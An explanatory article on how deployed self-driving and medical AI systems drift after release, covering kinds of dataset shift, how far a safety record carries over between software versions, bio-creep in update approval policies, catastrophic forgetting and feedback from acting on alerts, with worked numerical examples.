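# How self-driving and medical AI systems change after deployment, and how well the change can be predicted and detected

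## What can change after a self-driving or medical AI system is deployed

Self-driving cars and medical AI tools both rely on trained models, which are large sets of numbers that a computer has adjusted until they turn example inputs, such as camera images, X-rays or blood results, into useful outputs. Developers test such a system before they release it, and then people use it for years. During that time the maker updates the software, hospitals replace their scanners, cities rebuild their junctions, and doctors and passengers get used to the technology. How well the original test results predict the system's behaviour two years after release depends on what has changed since then. People often use the word "drift" for changes that have little in common.

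A driving system repeatedly does three jobs, according to the AI Engineer conference series' write-up of a talk on the robotaxi company Waymo. Perception identifies what is around the car, prediction forecasts how the scene will develop, and planning chooses the turns, acceleration and steering. If a cyclist wobbles beside a row of parked cars, perception locates her, prediction estimates the chance that she will swing out, and planning slows the car. Some developers merge the three jobs into a single "end-to-end" model, a trend that Waymo's head of onboard software criticised in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). An automated driving system (ADS) does all the driving within set conditions, whereas driver assistance needs a human to supervise it.

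A diagnostic model is usually simpler. It takes in an image or a patient's record and produces a score. If the score is above a threshold that someone has set, the software flags the patient, for example to be called back for further tests or checked for sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection). A doctor normally decides what to do about the flag.

In both kinds of system, the parameters are the numbers inside the model (its weights) and the thresholds applied to its output. Together they determine how the system responds to an input.

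### Where a change can come from

At least six things can change what a deployed system does or how useful its output is. The examples here are invented, but real cases of each kind exist.

- New weights. A maker retrains its lung-nodule model on 50,000 more scans. The new version finds smaller nodules, and it also flags some blood vessels that the old one ignored.
- A moved threshold. A hospital short of radiologists raises the threshold from 0.3 to 0.4 so that fewer scans need a second look.
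- Changed inputs. A city swaps its orange street lamps for white ones, and every night-time image from a car's cameras changes colour.
- A changed link between inputs and outcome. A new drug halves deaths from a disease, so the same blood results now go with half the risk.
- Changed use by people. Radiologists who began by reading every scan themselves drift, after a year, into reading closely only the ones with flags.
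- A wider area or purpose. A robotaxi company takes its software from a dry city to a snowy one, or a clinic tries a tool for adults on children.

Only new weights and a new threshold change the parameters. In the other four cases, the software that fails can be byte-for-byte identical to the software that passed the tests.

Two hospitals that bought the same product may be running models with different parameters. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), distinguishes customisation, in which a site picks settings from a range the maker has already validated, from localisation, in which the model is retrained on local data. After localisation, test results from one hospital are a less reliable guide to performance at another, because the two models have different parameters.

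Changes in how people use a tool can also develop too slowly for a pre-release trial to detect. An eight-week trial, for example, cannot measure a habit that takes a year to form. IMDRF lists over-reliance, fatigue with checking the output, and the gradual loss of clinical knowledge among the risks of human–AI interaction, and warns that such risks may develop over time and go undetected in both testing and early use.

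### Locked and continuously learning models

A locked model's parameters stay the same until its maker releases a new version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, similarly defines a locked model in *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) as one that gives the same output whenever it receives the same input and does not change with use. A continuously learning model keeps adjusting its parameters as it takes in new data, so the same scan could get different scores on Monday and Friday.

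Sources define "adaptive model" differently. FDA's *Digital Health and Artificial Intelligence Glossary* treats it as a synonym for a continually learning model. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026), written by FDA scientists, distinguishes the two: a continually learning model updates with each sample or task it meets, while an adaptive model changes in distinct versions. *Diverging regulatory DNA in adaptive medical AI* similarly distinguishes learning in near real time from periodic retraining under controlled release. The distinction matters a good deal for predictability because testers can evaluate a fixed version, whereas a model that learns from every patient is, strictly speaking, new and untested after each one.

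Nearly all medical AI in use is locked. *From image biomarkers to treatment decisions*, a review of AI in gynaecological cancer, describes most deployed systems as effectively locked. *Who moved my scan?* explains that in the United States, developers of many healthcare systems switch off learning at deployment to avoid having to seek FDA approval again. The practice dates back to at least 2019, when Zagoudis reported that the FDA's then commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, had called two early products locked, one for detecting diabetic eye disease and one for detecting signs of stroke on CT scans.

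Other regulators also discourage learning after deployment. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (Liu and Yu, 2026) reports that in China a device may not learn in use and major changes go back for review. *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* makes the weaker claim that the Chinese and Japanese regulators "tend to" approve locked versions. *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR* notes that European law has no explicit provision for algorithms that learn after deployment, and any significant change to an algorithm requires a new conformity assessment, which gives makers a reason to freeze their models. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications* argues that a pending reform would not allow open-ended learning either.

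Probably few or no authorised devices learn continuously. None of these reviews names a device that learns from patient to patient, and the incentives all favour locking. This is hard to confirm, because it would mean checking how each device updates, and the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* put the number of AI-enabled devices with US authorisation at about 1,450 in June 2026.

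The evidence for vehicles is weaker. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (2025) describes three components built on one underlying model: a Driver, a Simulator that trains and tests the Driver, and a Critic that evaluates the Driver's performance and finds areas to improve. This suggests that the learning happens at the company and the cars receive the result as a release (a new software version). No commercial operator is known to let a car's weights change as it drives, but this rests on an absence of reports rather than on rules like those of the medical regulators.

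Deployed systems change in steps. Between releases, a system responds to a given input as it did when it was tested. A new release can change its responses to many inputs at once. Burgon and colleagues note that a locked model can still lose accuracy between releases because the clinic around it changes.

Generative AI, which produces text or images, does not fit the definition of "locked" well. The FDA notes that such products may give different outputs for the same input by design, so even frozen weights would not satisfy the "same output" half of the definition. A device may also rely on another company's general-purpose model, which that company can replace on its own schedule. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) cites a study that gave OpenAI's GPT-4 the same radiology exam questions twice, several months apart. The model chose a different answer 25.5% of the time,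 but that figure may reflect ordinary randomness in its answers as well as changes to the model. For medical devices, the problem still lies mostly in the future, since the Congressional Research Service found no sign that the FDA had authorised any that use generative AI.

### Discrimination, calibration and operating point

Whether a diagnostic model has got worse depends on the measure. Discrimination is how well the model ranks people with the disease above people without it. It is usually measured by the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and an AUC of 1 is perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely the stated risks match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 20% of patients with a stated risk of 20%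 turn out to be ill. The operating point is the threshold above which the software flags a patient, and it sets the balance between missed cases and false alarms.

In a hypothetical hospital, 85 of 1,000 patients have a disease. The model gives each patient one of three scores, and the hospital's threshold is 15%. After the scanner's maker updates its image processing, every score is twice as high.

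| Group | Patients | With disease | Without disease | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 750 | 15 | 735 | 2% | 4% |
| Middle | 100 | 10 | 90 | 10% | 20% |
| High | 150 | 60 | 90 | 40% | 80% |

Before the update, the model is perfectly calibrated. The illness rate is 2% in the low-risk group, 10% in the middle group and 40% in the high-risk group. Only the high-risk group is above the threshold, so the model produces 60 correct flags and 90 false alarms. Its AUC is 0.84.

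The update doesn't change the order in which the model ranks patients by risk, so the AUC is still 0.84. But the middle group now scores 20% and crosses the threshold too. This finds ten more cases but doubles false alarms from 90 to 180. The model is also no longer calibrated, because every predicted risk is now twice the true risk.

The hospital could have produced exactly the same flags by lowering its threshold to 7.5% without changing the scanner. False alarms would also have doubled, but the scores would have stayed calibrated. Anyone tracking only the AUC would miss both changes. After the scanner update, raising the threshold to 30% would restore the old flags, but the scores would still be wrong if a doctor read them as risks.

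### Kinds of drift

*Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), a consensus review from an expert group at the UK's medicines and devices regulator, sorts drift by which part of the joint distribution P(X, y) has changed. X is the inputs and y is the outcome, such as whether the patient has the disease.

Data drift is a change over time in the inputs, P(X), such as when patients get older or roads get busier. Acquisition shift is data drift that comes from the scanner, sensor or processing software, as in the hypothetical hospital above. Prevalence shift is a change in how common the outcome is, P(y). Concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, P(y|X). For example, the same X-ray can correspond to a different outcome after a treatment changes the course of the disease or doctors redefine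 it.

Authors use different names for these changes. Rotalinti and colleagues call a change in P(X) "covariate drift" and a change in P(y) "target drift", and they include changes in how hospitals label cases in target drift. They classify a changed threshold as concept drift because, in their view, the maker has changed the model's internal definition of truth. It is clearer to classify it as a parameter change, since neither the patients nor the disease has changed.

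The categories also overlap mathematically. Overall prevalence is just the average of P(y|X) across all the inputs, so it cannot move unless P(X) or P(y|X) moves too. The textbook case of prevalence shift, which Guan and colleagues call label shift, assumes that ill patients look the way ill patients always did, healthy ones likewise, and only the mix differs. Bayes' rule then gives the correction. A patient's true odds of disease are the old odds multiplied by

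(new prevalence odds) ÷ (old prevalence odds).

Guan and colleagues give the example of a model trained in a hospital where 10% of patients have sepsis and then used in one where 20% do. The odds of sepsis rise from 1/9 to 1/4, a factor of 2.25. A patient to whom the model assigns a 10% risk therefore has a 20% risk, and one assigned 50% has a 69% risk. The model is no longer calibrated, but its AUC does not change, because the scores are distributed as before among patients with sepsis and among those without it.

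Acquisition shift does not fit neatly into the strict version of covariate shift that Guan and colleagues use, in which P(X) changes while P(y|X) stays the same. If new image processing brightens every scan, for example, a bright patch that once suggested a tumour may now be normal tissue. The relationship between the pixels and the outcome, P(y|X), has then changed too, even though the patients' bodies are the same.

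*The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021), a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine*, sorts the causes of dataset shift into three groups. Hospital staff may find these causes more useful than a list of distributions for knowing what to watch for. The first group is changes in technology, such as a routine update to a hospital's records software that redefines a variable a model depends on without anyone noticing. The second is changes in population and setting, such as an urban hospital buying rural practices, or the spread of statins, which left older models of heart risk miscalibrated. The third is changes in behaviour. For example, after a celebrity's diagnosis, people come in for tests with fewer symptoms or none. The AI itself can also change behaviour, and the letter cites a mammography aid on which radiologists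 relied so heavily that their own detection of disease got worse.

One cause can set off several kinds of drift together. Rotalinti and colleagues give the example of COVID-19 vaccination, which made the disease rarer and also weakened the link between infection and death. Their harder example is a sepsis model that works, because its alerts prompt early treatment, which alters patients' vital signs. Doctors also order different tests, and the old pattern of readings is no longer followed by the same outcome. They consider it an open problem to work out how much each kind of drift contributes to a fall in performance. A drop in accuracy is therefore not enough to identify the cause, which matters because the remedies differ. After pure data drift, a model may still rank patients correctly and need only a new threshold or no change at all, while concept drift calls for recalibration or retraining.

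### Three senses of "predictable"

Most tests measure average performance over many cases, such as the share of cancers found or the number of crashes per million miles. If a locked model stays in unchanged surroundings, a large and representative test predicts its average performance well. Once the surroundings change, predicting the model's performance also requires predicting how the hospital or city will change, which no test of the software can do. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest that gradual drift may unfold over five to ten years and abrupt drift within days or weeks. There is time to measure and correct gradual drift, but not the abrupt drift that a scanner update can cause.

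Single decisions are hard to predict. Engineers can replay a recorded input through a locked, non-generative model and get the same output every time, which helps them investigate failures. But this does little to help them predict new decisions, because the next patient or the next approach to the same junction never produces quite the same input. Liu and Yu describe how an attacker can flip a model's decision with a change too small to matter to a human. Averages can also hide many changes in single decisions. For example, if a new version corrects 30 of the old version's errors on 1,000 test scans and makes 20 new ones, accuracy rises by one percentage point, but 50 patients get a different answer. The 20 new errors are update-induced faults, which are faults that the earlier version did not show.

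Rare failures are the hardest to predict. Guan and colleagues contrast the "soft failure" of gradual drift with "hard failure", in which one input far outside the training data produces a confident and badly wrong output. A car may have no chance to try again after such an error. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo executive, told Axios that even the best AI models still hallucinate and that physical AI has no refresh button. Tests can miss rare faults because they include too few cases. If a fault affects one scan in 100,000, a test on 10,000 scans has about a one in ten chance of finding it, while a screening programme that reads a million scans a year would encounter it about ten times in that year.

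## How far a safety record carries over from one software version to the next

The simplest evidence that a system is safe is a long run without failures. If the chance of a failure is r in every mile, and what happens in one mile has no effect on the next, the chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − r)ⁿ. For small r this is very close to e^(−rn). A dangerous car is unlikely to have a long clean run, so the longer the run, the more confidently one can rule out a high failure rate. To claim with confidence C that the failure rate is at most r, the number of failure-free miles has to be

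n = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

For 95% confidence, −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, so the amount of failure-free operation needed to rule out a given failure rate is about three divided by that rate. The same rule applies to scans, so ruling out a fault that affects one scan in 100,000 takes about 300,000 scans without it.

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied the formula to self-driving cars. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that, they would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years. Reported injuries and crashes are more common than deaths, so the same test would take only 3.9 million miles without a reported injury, or 1.6 million without a reported crash.

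These are minimums, because they assume that nothing goes wrong. Estimating a fatality rate close to human drivers' rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than human drivers, a test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing it.

The 95% confidence level means that a car with a fatality rate above the human rate would have had at most a 5% chance of driving that far without a fatality, which is different from a 95% probability that the car is safe. The formula also assumes that the failure rate is constant and that the outcome of each mile is independent of the others. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako, 2022) shows how assessors can include their doubts about independence in the calculation. A software update is a more basic problem, because the updated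 car may respond differently from the one that drove the first 100 million miles.

### What one release can show on its own

On the strict view, a safety record does not carry over to a new version at all. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) reports that IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, accepts past operation as evidence only if it comes from an identical system used under identical conditions. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise requires that the testing behind a reliability claim use the same version of the software.

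Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but those miles span years of software updates. The fleet now drives more than 4 million miles a week, according to Alvarez (2026), *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles*. If, for illustration, each release lasted six weeks and ran on the whole fleet, each version would accumulate about 24 million miles.

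The table applies Waymo's overall crash rates to those 24 million miles. Its last column gives the chance of detecting a doubling of the rate with a test that gives a false alarm for at most 5% of harmless releases. The calculation overstates this chance because it treats the old rate as known exactly.

| Crash type | Rate per million miles | Expected in one release | Chance of noticing a doubling |
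|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 16 | about 94% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 7 | about 63% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | about 0.3 | about 10% |

A release that doubled the rate of injury crashes would probably show up before the next one replaced it, but a 50% increase would show up only about half the time. Even a tenfold increase in serious injuries would go unnoticed about a quarter of the time. Changes in the death rate are harder still to detect, because a version with the same death rate as the average American driver would have a 77% chance of getting through its six weeks without killing anyone. Driving 275 million miles at this pace would take about 16 months, or eleven or twelve releases.

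A longer interval between releases gives proportionally more driving data on each version, while a gradual rollout gives less. A new version can also be much worse in one situation without much effect on the overall injury rate, if that situation makes up a tiny part of all driving. One Waymo release, for example, handled stopped school buses wrongly.

Researchers can get more out of old data by looking for a trend across versions. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted growth models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements (when a human driver took over), recorded while the company kept updating its software. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) recommended such forecasts for planning but argued against basing safety decisions on them. A single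 version can be bad even when the trend has been improving for years, which is why *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls for some road testing of every version.

### Borrowing evidence from the old version

The strict rule discards a lot of relevant evidence. Most of the code, the training data and often the weights carry over from one version to the next, so a company that has driven 200 million miles surely knows something about its next release. Salako and colleagues consider it fair to call the rule "too Draconian". They accept that a small change can radically reduce reliability, but say this is rare and that old evidence stays relevant, only "a little less so". It is hard to work out how much less relevant the old evidence becomes.

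Some updates may barely affect safety, because many self-driving cars have a separate, simpler safety system that can stop the car if the main software goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues suggest that if this system prevents most accidents, a constant failure rate may be a tolerable first approximation even while the learned parts change. But they add that a new main system changes which failures the safety system has to catch.

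Researchers, many of them at City, University of London, have tried to quantify how far a safety record carries over using conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a probability for every possible failure rate and updates those probabilities as evidence comes in. When the evidence is a run with no failures, the result depends heavily on the starting probabilities, and nobody can justify a complete set of them. In the conservative method, the assessor states only a few beliefs. The method then uses the starting distribution that fits those beliefs and gives the least confidence after the update.

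For a single version, suppose the assessor is 90% sure that the car's fatality rate is no more than a hundredth of the human rate. The claim to prove is more modest, that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. In the worst case, there is a 90% chance that the car only just meets the hundredfold goal and a 10% chance that it is a hair worse than human. After n miles without a death, the odds in favour of the claim are

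(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × e^((p − ε)n)

where p is the human rate and ε is a hundredth of it. The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence means 19 to 1. That takes 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure. With only 10% initial confidence in the goal, it takes 476 million. The saving therefore comes from the initial belief, and 90% confidence in a car a hundred times safer than people is a lot to believe before any road testing. Zhao and colleagues say it could come from sources such as a safety system simple enough to verify by conventional methods, though they don't insist on that particular number.

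They then extend the method to an update. Version A has driven some distance without a death and version B replaces it. The assumptions are:

- Each version has its own constant chance of a fatal crash per mile, and miles are independent.
- Neither version has had a fatal crash.
- The assessor has confidence θ that version A meets the hundredfold goal.
- The assessor has confidence φ that version B is no worse than version A.
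- Neither version can be better than one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because tyres burst and engines fail whatever the software does.

If θ and φ are high enough (they must add up to more than 1), the worst case consists of three possibilities.

| Possibility | Starting probability | Version A's fatality rate | Version B's fatality rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both meet the goal | φ + θ − 1 | a hundredth of human | a hundredth of human |
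| Both just miss the human standard | 1 − θ | human | human |
| A was nearly perfect and B just misses | 1 − φ | almost zero | human |

A clean record for version A is evidence against the second possibility, because a car with the fatality rate of a human driver might well have killed someone by now. It isn't evidence against the third, since a nearly perfect version A would also have a clean record. Only driving version B can reduce that doubt.

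With θ at 90% and 69 million clean miles on version A, the whole record carries over if the assessor is certain that B is no worse, and B needs no further miles. With a 1% doubt, B needs about 19 million miles of its own, which is about five weeks of driving at Waymo's pace. With a 20% doubt, it needs around 170 million miles, or about ten months.

The last figure is more than twice what version A needed from scratch because the assessor had a direct 90% belief that A met the goal, but has only the weaker belief that B is probably no worse than A. If the assessor can justify the same direct belief about B, then B can also qualify from scratch with 69 million miles. Salako and colleagues add such a belief for both versions in some of their calculations, and find that it noticeably raises confidence in the new version.

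With a 20% doubt and the same settings, B needs at least about 160 million miles under the formula, however far A has driven. Past a certain point, adding to A's record raises B's requirement, because an extremely long clean record makes it more likely that A was nearly perfect, and nothing in the assessor's stated beliefs rules out a mediocre B following a nearly perfect A. A's record is enough by itself only if the doubt is below about 4% and A has driven roughly 500 million clean miles. Small doubts also add up over successive updates. If ten updates in a row each carry an independent 1% doubt, the chance that all ten were harmless is about 90%.

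The result is a guaranteed minimum level of confidence, not a forecast. It is based on a worst case that can fairly be called contrived, since few engineers would expect an update to turn a nearly perfect car into one that just misses the human standard. An assessor who has evidence against that case can add that evidence to the analysis. The method may be most useful for showing how much an informal argument that two versions are "basically the same software" depends on assuming they are similar.

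### When the doubt matters less

How much doubt about a new version matters depends on how rare failures have to be. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) considers a system that works on demand, such as an emergency shutdown, where one failure in 1,000 uses (0.1%) might be acceptable. The assessor is 99% sure that the old system is at least that good and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, its worst-case expected failure rate is 11%, because the method assumes that the system fails every time if either belief is wrong. Ten tests without a failure rule out a system that always fails and bring the rate down to 0.5%, and 1,000 bring it to 0.104%.

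This is encouraging for medical software, since a maker can run thousands of stored scans through a new version before release. But in this example the expected rate cannot fall below 0.1%, however many tests the new system passes, because the assessor holds no belief that the rate is lower than that.

Littlewood and colleagues also warn that reusing the old system's probability distribution as the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, this approach gives an expected failure rate of about 0.00008 after 10,000 tests without a failure, while the worst case is 0.00014. The difference arises because the improvement may have turned a terrible system, which tests would quickly expose, into a mediocre one that can pass a great many tests.

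Strigini (2025), in workshop slides, showed how doubt about a very low claimed failure rate can dominate the overall failure probability. If there is a 90% chance that a system fails once in 10 million missions and a 10% chance that it fails once in 100, its overall failure probability is about one in 1,000. He suggested keeping a backup claim, such as separate evidence that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000 even if the main argument is wrong. In his example, this would reduce the overall probability to about one in 100,000.

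A change in surroundings also raises the question of how far a safety record carries over. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) study an unchanged car that moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. If we are 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as winter evidence accumulates. They leave software updates to future work.

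The level of detail in the old record also matters. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a safety monitor that can fail by braking needlessly or by missing a real hazard. They find that if the log records only that the monitor failed, and not in which way, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic.

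Another approach, taken by Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, is to estimate the chance of an accident over a limited period, such as the fleet's next year, instead of a lifetime crash rate. A small fleet operates first, and its safe operation justifies a larger one. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) argues similarly that new aircraft need enough evidence for perhaps their first six months and can then build on the flights completed. Limiting the period suits software releases well, because a version that will be in use for six weeks only needs a six-week claim. It doesn't settle how much of the previous version's record counts on the new version's first day.

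### Whether a small update is a safe update

Engineers cannot be confident that a new version is no worse just because retraining barely changed the parameters, since a small change in parameters can cause a large change in behaviour.

There is a mathematical version of this intuition. For a given input, a Lipschitz bound says that

|new score − old score| ≤ L × (distance between the new and old parameters)

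where L is the most that the score can move per unit of parameter change. In a simple network, each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights and sets any negative results to zero. If retraining changes only one layer, the score can move by at most the size of the input, times the size of the change, times the largest factor by which each of the other layers can stretch a signal.

The bound is valid but seldom helpful for a deep network, because it multiplies together the most that each layer can amplify a signal. In a network with 20 layers, each of which can at most double a signal, the 19 layers other than the changed one give a factor of 2¹⁹, or about 524,000. Under the bound, a change of 0.00001 in one layer could then move the score for an input of size 1 by as much as 5.2, which is useless if scores run from 0 to 1. The bound is also far too pessimistic in most cases, because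 reaching it would require every layer to receive its signal in exactly the direction that it stretches most.

The distance between two versions' parameters can also overstate how much their behavior differs. Swapping two units inside a layer, along with all their connections, can change the parameters a lot without changing any output.

Even a tight bound on how much an update changes a model's scores does not show how many decisions will change, because that also depends on how many patients are near the decision threshold. For example, a model might multiply a measurement between 0 and 1 by a weight of 1.00 and flag the patient if the result is at least 0.50. If retraining changes the weight to 1.01, no patient's score moves by more than 0.01, but patients with measurements between about 0.495 and 0.50 are newly flagged. In a clinic with 10,000 patients whose measurements are spread evenly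 between 0 and 1, that is about 50 people. In a clinic of the same size where 2,000 patients have measurements spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.50, it is about 990.

The number of decisions that change between versions depends on how many cases sit close to the decision threshold, which engineers can't determine from the parameters alone. In a car, a changed decision also affects later inputs, because a car that brakes half a second later encounters a different scene. Engineers call case-by-case disagreement between versions predictive churn, and they can measure it directly by running both versions on the same inputs.

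Salako and colleagues suggest instead basing the confidence on how often similar fixes to similar systems have made things worse. They also list features of an update that support a claim of "no worse", such as removing known defects or adding an independent safety monitor, but note that bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 4% of updates do harm takes about 75 harmless updates in a row, or more than eight years at one every six weeks. Six weeks of driving is also too little to tell whether any one of those updates has made fatal crashes more likely.

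## Why repeated updates and retraining can lower performance

Makers can rarely prove that an update does no harm, so regulators might settle for evidence that the new version is not much worse than the old one. This standard is reasonable for one update, but the small losses it permits can add up over many. Retraining can also make a model worse at the kinds of cases it learned earlier, or train it on records that its own alerts have distorted. Almost all the evidence for these problems comes from theory and simulation, and almost all of it concerns medicine. However, a car maker that compared each release only with the previous one could also accumulate small losses.

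### Small losses that add up

The first problem, which statisticians call bio-creep, is familiar from drug trials. A company can sometimes win approval for a drug by showing that it is non-inferior, meaning worse than the existing treatment by no more than a set margin. If each newly approved drug becomes the comparison for the next, the last drug in the chain may be much worse than the first.

Suppose a diagnostic model has an AUC of 0.90, and each update is allowed to lower the AUC by up to 0.01 from the previous version. Ten updates could each pass and together lower the AUC to 0.80. Given one ill and one healthy patient, the model would then rank the healthy patient higher in 20% of pairs, up from 10%. If each update had to stay within 0.01 of the original model, the AUC could not fall below 0.89.

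Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied a stricter test with several measures of performance. A new version may replace an old one if, for every measure,

new score ≥ old score − margin

and the new version is strictly better on at least one measure. Their simulations used sensitivity (the share of ill patients whom the model flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients whom it leaves alone), with a margin of five percentage points.

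Performance can decline over a series of updates, a problem called bio-creep, even if every update must improve at least one measure. In one simulation, each proposed update lowered one of two measures by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the next update did the reverse. Each update was acceptable compared with the previous version, but every two updates left both measures 1.25 points lower. A maker acting in good faith might cause this by seeking a cheaper model that needs fewer inputs, or by repeatedly overfitting to its training data.

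Some harmful updates also pass by chance, because each test uses a limited number of patients. If 20 harmful updates each have a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one does.

Feng and colleagues compared six approval policies. The table shows the average of sensitivity and specificity at the end of two simulations. The first used the alternating losses. In the second, the proposed models improved for a while and then repeatedly got worse and better.

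| Policy | What a new version has to pass | Steadily worsening proposals | Proposals that rise and fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | Nothing | No better than guessing | 0.71 |
| Reset | Comparison with the last approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Baseline | Comparison with the original | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| BAC | Comparison with every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| BABR | Comparison with every approved version, with less strict statistical tests after a proven improvement | 0.78 | 0.80 |
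| Fixed | No updates allowed | 0.79 | 0.70 |

Reset approved about nine of the worsening updates, which lowered both measures by around seven points. Baseline, which compares each update with the original model, prevented that decline but did badly in the other simulation. Once the model had improved well beyond the original, an update that made it much worse could still pass the comparison. Comparing with the original therefore limits the total loss but doesn't protect later gains. BAC and BABR limit the loss and protect the gains, and they also tighten the statistical tests to allow for the number of updates.

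The stricter policies are slower to approve good updates. In a third simulation, the maker retrained the same model on a growing pile of data. Every policy that allowed updates ended with sensitivity and specificity of about 95%, compared with 57% and 69% for the model that never changed. But averaged over the whole period, both measures were above 92% under Blind and 82% to 86% under BAC. If most updates are improvements, a stricter policy leaves patients with a less accurate model for longer.

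BAC and BABR also limit errors only within a moving window of time, and Feng and colleagues suggest that human experts could do a fuller review every couple of years. Both methods' guarantees assume that the patient population stays the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) tries to remove that assumption. When Feng and colleagues simulated a setting where which of two versions was better kept changing, BAC averaged 69% on both measures, slightly worse than the 71% from never updating.

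### Forgetting old cases

If a manufacturer retrains a model only on images from a new scanner, the model may become less accurate on images from the old one, because the retraining does not correct errors on those images.

A toy model with one weight shows how retraining on images from a new scanner can raise the error on images from the old one. The best weight is 1 for the old scanner and 3 for the new one, and the error is the squared distance from the best weight. Retraining only on new images moves the weight from 1 to 3, which lowers the error on new images from 4 to 0 but raises the error on old images from 0 to 4. Training on an equal mix of old and new images gives a weight of 2 and an error of 1 on both.

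With many more weights, a large network can often handle images from both the old and new scanners, but it may still become less accurate on the old scanner's images if they are left out of later training. Engineers call a severe loss of this kind catastrophic forgetting. To limit it, they can keep the old images in the training set, which requires storing patient data for years. Alternatively, they can use methods such as elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to the weights that matter most for old cases but can slow learning on new ones.

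*Robust by Design* (Daouk, Becker and colleagues, 2026) tested a limit on how much performance a model may lose in an update. The model classifies images of glomeruli, the tiny filters in the kidney, by whether they show a type of lupus damage that affects treatment. The procedure adds a new image to the training data only if it resembles the existing images and the model classifies it confidently. After retraining, the procedure rejects the new version if AUC, accuracy, sensitivity or specificity has fallen by more than 5% on a fixed test set.

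Researchers retrained the model five times, once for each of five images. The AUC stayed at about 0.92 and accuracy at about 89%, but sensitivity fell every time, from about 62.6% to between 59.9% and 61.1%. The test set had about 257 images with the damage, so each retrained model missed four to seven more cases.

Forgetting probably didn't cause this drop. Specificity rose slightly each time, so the retrained models may just have had a stricter threshold for flagging. Chance could also explain the drop, because all five comparisons used the same original model. If that model happened to score a little high on the test set, all five retrained versions would look worse.

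Daouk and colleagues don't specify whether their 5% limit applies to changes from the original model or from the previous version, so it's unclear whether the limit would stop bio-creep. They report changes from "the original results", which suggests the original model. But all five percentages imply the same starting sensitivity, so the retrainings were separate, the previous version was always the original, and the experiment didn't test a chain of updates. A limit relative to the original would keep sensitivity at about 59.5% or higher, while a limit relative to the previous version would let ten updates lower it to 37.5%.

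The procedure also labels each new image with the model's own prediction, so a confident mistake would enter the training data as a fact.

### When a model changes the outcomes it learns from

A model can distort its training data even when hospitals record every outcome correctly, because staff act on its alerts. For example, a model might flag 100 of 1,000 patients as likely to deteriorate, and staff might then prevent 90% of the deteriorations in that group by treating those patients early.

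| Group | Patients | Deteriorations if nobody sees the alerts | Deteriorations if staff act on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 50 | 5 |
| Not flagged | 900 | 45 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 95 | 50 |

If nobody sees the alerts, half of the 100 flagged patients deteriorate, against 5% of the others, and the AUC of the flag is 0.74. Once staff act on the alerts, the rate is 5% in both groups and the AUC is 0.50. The alerts prevent 45 deteriorations, but in the records the flag looks no better than picking patients at random. A model retrained on those records would learn that the warning signs don't predict deterioration. It would stop flagging these patients, so staff would no longer prevent those 45 deteriorations.

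A treatment that works 90% of the time is an extreme case. If early treatment prevented only 10% of the deteriorations, the AUC would fall from 0.74 to 0.72.

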